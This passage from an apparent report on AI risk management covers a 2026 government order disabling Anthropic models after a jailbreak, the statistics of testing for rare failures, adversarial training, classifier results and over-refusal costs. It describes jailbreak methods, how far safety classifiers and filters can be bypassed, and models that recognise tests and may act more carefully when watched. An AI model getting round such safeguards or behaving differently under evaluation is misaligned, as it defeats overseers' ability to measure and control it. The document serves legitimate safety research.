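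One weakness of measuring against existing tools is that two companies could release equally dangerous models and each defend its own by pointing to the other's. Withdrawing only one would achieve little, but withdrawing both might prevent a lot of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also notes that developers use different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. That is a reasonable ground for a stricter limit on p, since a more capable model's failures can do more harm. It also weakens Anthropic's warning about halting all releases, because the government wasn't applying its standard to weaker models. But h depends on the particular failure, so when Fable 5 gives the same help as Haiku 4.5, that help is no more dangerous.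 To justify the order on the basis of Amazon's report, the government needed evidence that the method could unlock abilities only Mythos had, and it has published none.

Anthropic had helped raise the government's estimate of h. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had called Mythos too dangerous for a broad release. It also reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's argument that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

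The legal grounds were mostly about q, or who would be sending the inputs. The order covered every foreign national, including the staff of British hospitals that were using Fable 5 for research, according to the MP Tom Tugendhat in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). An order aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence services would have tried to keep out only a few very dangerous users. Anthropic replied that it already blocked access from China and kept customer data for 30 days to detect attacks. If the real fear was that China would copy the model, the formula doesn't capture it well, because someone can copy a model by sending ordinary questions and collecting acceptable answers.

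Nobody disputed N, but the two sides drew opposite conclusions from it. With hundreds of millions of users, there were more chances for something to go wrong. However, Anthropic also saw those users as people who would lose a useful product.

The two models came back on different terms. For Mythos 5, Lutnick changed q in his letter of 26 June by choosing who could use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate, reserved the right to change the list of permitted users at any time and noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards for releases. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI that same week to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

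Anthropic reduced p for Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

A 99% block rate falls far short of the strict worst-case standard. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and each attempt costs a cent, an attacker who can keep trying will spend about $1 per success on average. The repair is adequate only if a success is worth very little to the attacker, and Anthropic says that the few responses that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The government in effect accepted a limit on p · h when it lifted the controls. It could hardly have insisted on zero, since Anthropic had told it that no developer could achieve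 that.

Whether Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when officials first asked is a separate question. A short pause does little harm compared with a disaster, and on the afternoon of 12 June neither side could be sure what else the method would unlock. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that there had been no real jailbreak, that Anthropic should have taken the model down anyway, and that a government needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason. An earlier post, *The Once And Future Fable #2*, warned that the company may be the one that is wrong next time.

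## What testing can show about very rare failures

The limits on p(x) in the previous section go as low as one in 100 trillion. A developer who adopts such a limit could try to check whether a model meets it by running many tests and counting the failures. But when failures are this rare, the count will almost always be zero, which is weaker evidence than people tend to expect.

### The rule of three

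Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from some population, runs the model once on each, and sees no failures. If each test has a failure probability of p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because e^(−3) is about 0.05, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. If p were higher than 3/n, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. When p(x) differs between inputs, the rule gives an upper limit on its average over the population the tester draws from. That average is A if the tester draws from ordinary traffic.

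After a million clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion queries. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests, roughly one day of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025. At one cent each, these tests would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford. Lowering the limit to one in 100 trillion would take 300 trillion clean tests, which would cost $3 trillion and exceed 300 years of traffic at the June 2025 rate.

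A single failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A tester who sees one failure in three billion tests would therefore need about 4.7 billion tests in total, with no second failure, to support a limit of one in a billion.

The chance that p is below 3/n also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing, so the limit doesn't mean that this chance is 95%. A tester who starts out thinking that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely should, after a million clean tests, expect about a 50% chance that the next million will be clean and about a 0.1% chance that the next billion will be. A tester with good independent reasons to expect a tiny p can be more optimistic, but very little of that confidence comes from the tests.

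Real tests also tend to provide less information than their number suggests. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose a million tests consist of 1,000 inputs run 1,000 times each, and every input either always fails or never does. The repeated runs then add no information, and the limit on the share of failing inputs is three in 1,000.

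The tests also depend on recognizing failures when they occur. If an automated judge misses a quarter of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000, three billion tests produce 30,000 false alarms, and people have to check all of them before concluding that the model never failed. Zhao also points out that changing the model, its standing instructions or its filters can invalidate earlier evidence. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat the tests each time.

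### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers who write software for aircraft and other dangerous machines faced this problem long before chatbots. Suppose a flight-control program must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

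In the early 1990s, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid the impractical amount of testing needed to show that failures are very rare. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and found that these don't avoid it either.

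They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams each write a version of a program so that one version can make up for another's mistakes. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the teams may have made the same mistake, and checking for joint failures this rare would take as much testing as before. A developer who multiplies a model's failure probability by the share of failures that a safety classifier misses makes the same assumption of independence.

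Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. They concluded that engineers would have to accept that nobody had solved this problem for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also recognizes that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

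Chatbots are faster to test than aircraft. Each test takes seconds and a company can run thousands at once, so it is feasible to test whether a chatbot fails less than once in a billion queries. But chatbots are harder to test in most other respects. Engineers know roughly what readings an aircraft's sensors will send, whereas a chatbot's users can type anything, and some of them are trying to make it fail.

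Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will happen in use, and illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults fixed is therefore a poor measure of reliability in ordinary use, which is one of the best-known lessons from older software. But an attacker who knows about a 5,000-year fault can trigger it every minute, so Zhao treats security as a separate matter that needs its own argument.

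### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, so an input with a p(x) of one in 100 usually looks the same as an input with a p(x) of zero. Their method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, uses the probabilities themselves:

1. Draw a set of test queries, perhaps 1,000, from some population.
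2. Estimate p(x) for each query, for example by repeated sampling.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest p(x) and convert each value to a score, −log(−log p(x)).
4. Fit a straight line to the relationship between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the p(x) that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The line then amounts to

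−log Q(n) = C / n^d

where C and d are constants that the tester gets from the fit. Suppose one query in 100 has a p(x) of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a p(x) of at least 10^−4. A tenfold increase in n has halved the exponent from 8 to 4, so the forecast is 10^−2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for one in 100,000. A tester who saw nothing worse than one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries would then expect the worst of 100,000 to fail about one time in ten.

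The main experiment covered information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit that information. Jones and colleagues then used only small sets of these queries to forecast how four models would respond to large sets.

This experiment mostly did not use repeated sampling because it would have taken too much compute. It instead used the probability that the model would give one particular sentence containing the key fact. That probability can be calculated in a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same help, so it is much lower than the real p(x).

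When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes, 72% were. The remaining forecasts were often far off, since the average error over all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Many of these errors don't matter in practice, because some of the true values were below 10^−20, where even the difference between 10^−25 and 10^−30 is unimportant.

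A developer who relied on the forecasts would have underestimated the danger 34% of the time, and underestimating is worse for safety than overestimating. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, would have underestimated it 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, which is closer to what a developer needs. They sent 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 or 500 responses to each, and counted a response as a failure if it contained a key word. The forecasts of the highest p(x) were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the highest value in the test set would not be exceeded gave errors of about a factor of three. When the highest p(x) was below 0.5 in the test set but above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

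These are good results for such small test sets, but they depend on two assumptions that often fail in real use: that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. If people start using a model in a new way, or an attacker refines a request after each refusal, the line describes the wrong population. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest building test sets from past usage.

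The experiments also never extrapolated to more than 1,000 times the size of the test set, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating to a million times the size. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked, and in a related experiment their forecasts became more exaggerated the further they extrapolated.

The method's biggest weakness is that it works only when tests show some sign of the dangerous inputs. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss the poison request from the opening example. Every p(x) would come out as zero, and there would be no line to fit. The method suits models whose refusals gradually weaken as requests become more effective, but it can't detect the danger in a model that behaves perfectly until it receives one unusual trigger.

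### Sampling from a less safe copy

Repeated sampling is wasteful because nearly all the responses are harmless. If p(x) is one in a million, 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of containing no failure. Angell and colleagues reduce the waste with importance sampling, in which a tester samples from a distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the difference.

They sample from a less safe copy of the model. To make the copy, they record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and subtract one average from the other. Adding this difference to the copy's activity while it writes makes harmful answers more likely, a technique called activation steering. Both models assign a probability to any given response, so the tester can calculate how much likelier the copy was to write it, and can reduce its weight to match:

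p(x) ≈ the average, over the copy's responses, of h × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose there is only one harmful response, which the original gives one time in a million and the copy gives one time in ten. Of 1,000 samples from the copy, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as a 100,000th of a failure. Together they count as a thousandth of a failure, and dividing by 1,000 samples gives the correct rate of one in a million. Getting 100 failures from the original would take about 100 million samples.

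Real harmful responses vary widely, so the actual reduction in samples was much smaller. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling requires, and could estimate a p(x) of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

A copy can also be too unsafe. If it mostly writes harmful answers that the original would almost never give, those answers get almost no weight in the estimate, and the copy may never write the harmful answers that account for most of the original's failures. The estimate will then usually be too low. To avoid this, Angell and colleagues mix the copy's probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by trying them on a tenth of the requests.

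Most of the estimates agreed with a check based on 10,000 plain samples, but that check is of little use when p(x) is far below one in 10,000. This range includes the estimate of roughly one in a million for Phi-4 on the original question about xenophobia and an estimate of five in a trillion for another question. The much higher estimates for some paraphrases are more trustworthy, because plain sampling confirmed that the most harmful ones often cause failures.

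The method needs the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model such as Claude. It fits well with Jones and colleagues' approach, which needs a way to measure p(x) for each test query using little compute. Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with 7,725 paraphrased requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The forecast worked well, but the test was fairly easy because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both.

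### What three other methods measure

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails when its outputs for one fixed input are random. Other methods sample inputs from some population and measure how many of them lead to failure. A low failure rate of one kind implies little about the other. A model may almost never fail on a particular request and still fail on a large share of requests, or it may fail often on that request but on few others.

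In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also study one input at a time, but they look for a lower bound on p(x) that is certain. They treat the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The total probability of the harmful responses found so far can't exceed p(x), however many remain undiscovered. A program searches the tree by following branches that are fairly likely and on which the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less of the harmful probability and the bound is lower, but it still holds.

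In one experiment, researchers asked Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling found no failures and showed only that p(x), the probability of a harmful response, was below about 28%, at 95% confidence. The tree search proved that p(x) was at least three in 100 trillion. This request alone would therefore make Phi-4 fail a standard that limited p(x) to one in 100 trillion for every input. For a similar request to a small Llama model, the best lower bound was about six in ten million. Both results depend on a crude test that counted any response containing one of three chemical names as harmful.

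The range from three in 100 trillion to 28% is enormous, and its upper end still comes from ordinary sampling. Adding up the probabilities of harmless responses in the same tree could in principle give a guaranteed upper limit. But to prove that p(x) is below one in a billion, the search would have to find harmless responses that together account for all but a billionth of the total probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^640 possible responses of 128 tokens, and usually no small group of them accounts for nearly all the probability.

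*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies failures on random inputs. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring a failure rate that low to within about 10% takes around ten million ordinary tests. The paper uses templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers, and finds that failures cluster heavily. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

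The method runs in ten rounds. After each round, it shifts the sampling toward names and numbers that appeared in failures, and at the end it corrects for the shift as importance sampling does. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. Savings of less than a factor of ten were much more common.

The method saves no samples until it finds a failure, because a round without failures leaves the next round's sampling unchanged. For models with no failures in a million draws, the upper limit on the failure rate was 5.3 in a million, the same as with plain sampling. The constant is 5.3 instead of 3 because Kim and colleagues used a two-sided 99% interval. To save money, they also drew from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so a million draws provide less evidence than a million fresh tests.

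Eshra and colleagues approach rare behavior in stages. To find out how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to their artificial prompts, they started with 1,000 random ones. The longest 10% of responses passed 878 tokens. They then generated variations on the prompts behind those responses, kept only the ones that still passed 878, and found that the longest 10% of the new responses passed 1,719. The next threshold was 8,118. In the last group, about a third reached 20,000, which gives

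0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 responses. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced only about one response that long, too few for a reliable estimate.

The method works because length varies by degree, so each stage can start from the near misses of the previous one. A model that either refuses to explain a nerve agent or explains it fully produces no near misses. Eshra and colleagues also found that changing the outside model that generates the prompts could change an estimate by up to a factor of 100. They claim accuracy only in the range where they compared their results with plain sampling.

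| Method | What varies at random | What it provides | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Inputs from a stated population | Forecast of the highest p(x) among many more inputs | Token probabilities or many responses |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs for one fixed input | Estimate of p(x) | Model weights |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Outputs for one fixed input | Certain lower limit on p(x) | Model weights |
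| Kim and colleagues | Versions of a template, with a majority vote over several outputs | Average failure rate | Responses only |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Share of prompts whose responses pass a threshold | Responses only |

None of these methods measures W, the highest p(x) among all reachable inputs. Two require someone to choose the input first, and the other three depend on a population of inputs that may leave out the worst one. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses a more realistic population but can't measure failures this rare.

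### One failure can refute what no number of successes can prove

A model fails the worst-case standard if even one reachable input has a p(x) above ε. If ε is zero, one bad response is enough to show that it fails.

If ε is above zero, one failure doesn't show that the model has broken the limit, so the tester has to send the input again. A model with a p(x) of one in a million on every input meets a limit of one in a million, but a tester who sends it a billion different requests should still expect about 1,000 failures. If a request that failed once fails again in three of ten new tries, the model has almost certainly broken the limit, because the chance of this at a p(x) of one in a million is less than one in a million billion. The tree search can sometimes prove that the model has broken the limit.

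Passing random tests doesn't prove that a model never fails. Suppose a tester draws three billion of the 10^500 possible 100-token inputs at random and the model handles them all perfectly. By the rule of three, the model could still fail every time on up to a billionth of the inputs. That would be 10^491 inputs, and failing on just one is enough to miss the worst-case standard. A bigger sample lowers this bound, but no feasible sample brings it close to zero.

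Testers could generalize from a sample if they knew that similar inputs always had similar failure probabilities. Plaut and colleagues' safety guarantee for learning agents relies on an assumption of this kind. But a slight change of wording can raise p(x) enormously, as it did for Phi-4. Zhao describes a comparable result for accuracy, in which changing the format of the prompts but not their meaning shifted one Llama model's score by as much as 76 percentage points. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that responds safely to one request will respond safely to similar requests.

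Testing works much better for the average-case standard, where it can both support and refute a claim. If a model failed on one ordinary query in 1,000, it would have about a one in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 such queries without a failure, so a clean run of that length is excellent evidence that the model's failure rate is lower than one in 1,000.

Unsuccessful searches for a bad input also provide some evidence that none exists. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and that a planned search would have a 90% chance of finding it if it does. If the search finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 9%. The weak point in this calculation is the 90% figure, which is a guess about how well the searchers would do against a model they haven't broken. FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have deserved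 less weight than a search with a 90% success rate, since the UK institute's experts had broken earlier versions within hours.

A model may also recognize a test, as GPT-5.2 usually did with conventional ones. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, we can't use a clean test record to put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use. A model may also mistake real use for a test, as Anthropic's model did when it took real systems for simulated ones.

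### What formal verification can do

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once. In formal verification, engineers use an exact description of a system to prove that it can never break a stated rule. According to Nazeri and colleagues, formal verification has made significant progress for simpler neural networks, such as image classifiers. For transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, researchers have mostly tried to certify that small changes to an input, such as replacing a word with a synonym, won't change the result.

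These methods don't readily extend to a large language model that writes whole responses, because there are too many possible inputs and outputs, the model picks tokens at random, and the probabilities in question may be tiny. The strongest guarantee Nazeri and colleagues can prove is a lower limit on p(x) for one input, which can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

Even with much better methods, somebody would have to write the rule in a form that a proof can use. "Never output these three words" is exact, but it would forbid a harmless chemistry lesson and allow a recipe that uses other names. "Never help anyone make a weapon" is closer to what people want, but nobody has defined it exactly. A developer could use a second neural network to classify which outputs count as help. The proof would then show only that the second network never flags an output, and that network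 may miss some harmful ones.

Proofs are already practical for small programs around a model. The server code that enforces the $100 refund limit in the earlier example may be only a few lines long, and an engineer can prove that it never issues a refund above $100, whatever the model writes. But that proof covers only refunds, and the same server would pass along instructions for making a poison without any check.

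## Whether training and filtering can meet the standard, and at what cost

Nobody can prove that a large language model meets the worst-case standard, but developers can try to get closer to it. They train the model on inputs that make it fail, and they add filters to stop the failures that remain.

### Redwood Research's story filter

In 2022 Redwood Research tried to build a system that would continue stories without ever injuring a character. The system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because ordinary people can easily recognize them, although no program could check for them reliably.

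The system's generator, a language model trained on fan fiction, proposed the next sentence. Its filter, a smaller model, then estimated the probability that the sentence added an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and the generator tried again.

The team first trained the filter on about 166,000 story excerpts labeled by contractors. It then did three rounds of adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them.

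1. Contractors wrote excerpts that contained an injury but got a low score from the filter.
2. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, paraphrased those excerpts, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the filter.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with software that highlighted the words affecting the score most and suggested replacements that would lower it.

After each round, the team trained a new filter on all the examples collected so far. Against the original filter, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a new failure with the software and 20 minutes without it. Against the final filter, they needed 26 minutes with it and 44 without it. Adversarial training had roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, which is a small improvement for a standard that may require failures to become thousands or millions of times harder to find.

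The team also tested the filters on 100,033 random excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The original filter missed two of these, and the filters from the three rounds missed three, two and two. These counts show no large difference between the filters, but they are too low to show a smaller one.

Most of the system's reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final filter rejected any sentence it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. These figures imply that about one accepted sentence in 37,000 contained an injury, compared with one in 41 before filtering. The filter also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this hardly affected the stories. People who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

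Strict filtering reduces a chatbot's usefulness more than a story generator's. A story can continue in thousands of harmless ways, so if the filter rejects one sentence, the generator can write another. But someone who asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol needs the answer to that question, and if a filter blocks it, the chatbot can't substitute a different one.

### Why Redwood thought it had fallen short

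Redwood Research wanted a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concluded that the system "fell well short of that target" and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. The filter still failed on random excerpts and accepted some blatant injuries. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes constructing a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

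The team had several explanations. It had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the filter was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the filter only once while contractors were using the final software, which let them repeat a few simple tricks. The filter was probably also too small to learn much from the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out software-assisted examples as harmless, although most contained injuries.

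Redwood also suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors who attacked it. If so, the doubled attack times overstate the improvement, because an attacker with a different style would have found the filter about as weak as before. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to keep inventing new attacks.

The project's results leave open whether adversarial training can work, and Redwood didn't treat them as clearly negative. Many of the failures happened because the filter didn't recognize that a sentence implied an injury. Redwood expected that catastrophes that take skill to cause, such as hacking a data center, would be easier for a model to avoid, because it would only have to not try.

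### Why making a behavior rarer may not be enough

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, identified a theoretical obstacle that more careful training might not remove. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components give to it, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. It is as if one component were chosen at random to write the text, with probability α of choosing the ill-behaved one.

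As the text grows, the weights shift toward whichever component was more likely to have produced it. An attacker can therefore type sentences typical of the ill-behaved component and make the model continue in the same manner. The constant β measures how quickly this works, since each such sentence typically multiplies the odds in favor of the ill-behaved component by at least e^β.

The theorem scores behavior from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). Suppose the ill-behaved component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before. Then for any small margin η, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + η, and this prompt needs to be no longer than about

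(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4) sentences

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, let α be one in a billion and β be 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. After four sentences, the odds are about one to two. After five, they are more than 70 to one in favor of the ill-behaved component. With a margin of 0.01, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved component another billion times rarer would add only about four more.

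Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. Adding a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The copy was only a stand-in for the ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from a real model, and being disagreeable is very different from helping with a weapon.

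In the experiments, β was also about five times higher for the chat model than for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behavior rarer but also let shorter prompts trigger it.

### What the mixture assumption leaves out

The theorem applies only to models with an ill-behaved component of the required kind, so it doesn't show, as people sometimes say, that some prompt can bring out any behavior that has a probability above zero. The second chatbot from the opening section has no such component. It fails at random, one time in a million on every input, so no input makes its failure likely, and a bad sentence in the prompt doesn't raise the chance of another.

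Any model's probabilities can be split algebraically into a better part and a worse part. The substantive assumption is that the worse part keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the better part, however long the text gets. Jailbreaks that work by getting a model to play a villain suggest that some real models come fairly close to meeting this assumption. For such models, training would have to remove the worse part completely or change how the model responds to context, since just lowering its weight, α, helps very little.

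Limiting the length of inputs could help in principle. In the example above, a two-sentence limit would keep the odds at about one in 45,000. But the formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and a cleverer prompt may be shorter. The limit would also have to cover the whole conversation, because Wolf and colleagues prove a similar result for attackers who spread their text over many turns, although these attackers need more text in total because each well-behaved reply shifts the weights back. Almost nobody would want a chatbot that could read only two sentences. With a limit of 100 sentences, keeping the odds below one in a million would require an α below about 10^−223.

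An outside filter changes more if it can reject every response. Wolf and colleagues also consider a system that writes n responses and returns the best one. This adds only ln(n)/β to the length of the prompt an attacker needs, or 1.4 sentences for 1,000 responses when β is 5, because a prompt that makes nearly every response bad leaves no good one to return. A filter that can reject all the responses avoids this problem, so the attacker has to find an input that defeats both the model and the filter. Such an input may well exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because it puts no limit on how often the filter catches bad responses.

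### Anthropic's safety classifiers

Most filters that AI companies now use are safety classifiers, separate models that scan inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. For instance, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version reduced both problems.

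That version judged requests and responses separately, so it could miss a response that seemed harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that reads the two together. Doing this for every conversation made the safeguards use 50% more compute, so the researchers added a lighter first check called a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate model. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

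The table compares these systems with the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 before the model returned in July 2026. The figures for the first two come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System | Attacks | Harmless requests refused | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38% more than before | 23.7% |
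| Constitutional Classifiers++ | One serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |
| Classifier added to Fable 5 | Blocks one reported method in over 99% of cases | More than before, no figure announced | No figure announced |

The successor's clearest achievement is that it flags few requests and adds little computing. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts every flagged request, including any that really were dangerous. The computing cost varies between models, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that classifiers make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some of them.

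The evidence that the successor is harder to break is weaker. In the same series of tests, attackers found one serious jailbreak of the successor in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 of the older design in 695,000. At the older design's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The successor is probably stronger, but this result doesn't establish that very firmly.

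Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the new system, which Cunningham and colleagues defined here as one that gets detailed answers to all eight of the weapons questions set for attackers. The one serious jailbreak worked on at least six, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, which would meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks of an intermediate version, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

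Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a less capable model. One method that got past the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. This loss of capability lowers the harm from a success, h(x), even where p(x) is high. But the loss differed between the two methods, so attackers may find others that reduce capability less.

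Anthropic trained the Fable 5 classifier to block the method that Amazon's researchers had found, which was in effect one more round of adversarial training. Blocking that method 99% of the time shows that the repair worked, but Redwood's experience is a good reason to treat this as little evidence that the classifier will block methods nobody has reported yet.

### What it costs to refuse harmless requests

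Even a small over-refusal rate affects many people. A filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would block a million a day if people sent a billion. At 0.38%, the rate for Anthropic's first classifiers, it would block 3.8 million, and at 0.05%, 500,000.

Attacks are usually much rarer than harmless requests, so most of what a filter blocks can be harmless even if the filter is very accurate. Suppose a filter receives a billion harmless requests and 1,000 attacks a day, and it blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests and 99% of the attacks. It then blocks a million harmless requests and 990 attacks, or about 1,010 harmless requests for every attack. If each wrong refusal wastes ten cents' worth of a user's time, users lose about $101 for each attack stopped. That loss is well worth accepting to prevent an attack that would do $10,000 of harm, but not to prevent a rude joke.

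The same reasoning gives a rule for how strict a filter should be. Let r be the probability that a request is harmful, c the cost of wrongly refusing it and h the harm from wrongly allowing it. Blocking makes sense when r · h is greater than (1 − r) · c, which means when

r > c / (c + h)

If c is ten cents, a filter should block anything with more than about a 9% chance of doing $1 of harm, or more than a one in 100,000 chance of doing $10,000 of harm. For $100 billion of harm, the threshold is one in a trillion. No classifier can estimate probabilities that small, so in practice the developer would have to block the whole topic or find another way to control the harm.

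A strict filter also blocks fewer harmless requests when its topic is narrow. Suppose 100,000 of the billion daily requests are harmless chemistry questions that resemble requests for help with a nerve agent. A filter that blocks half of them makes 50,000 mistakes a day. If 100 million requests are about programming, a filter that wrongly blocks only 1% of them makes a million mistakes a day. Equally strict filters for 20 separate topics, each blocking a different 0.1% of harmless traffic, would block 20 million harmless requests a day, and most of those topics might involve little danger.

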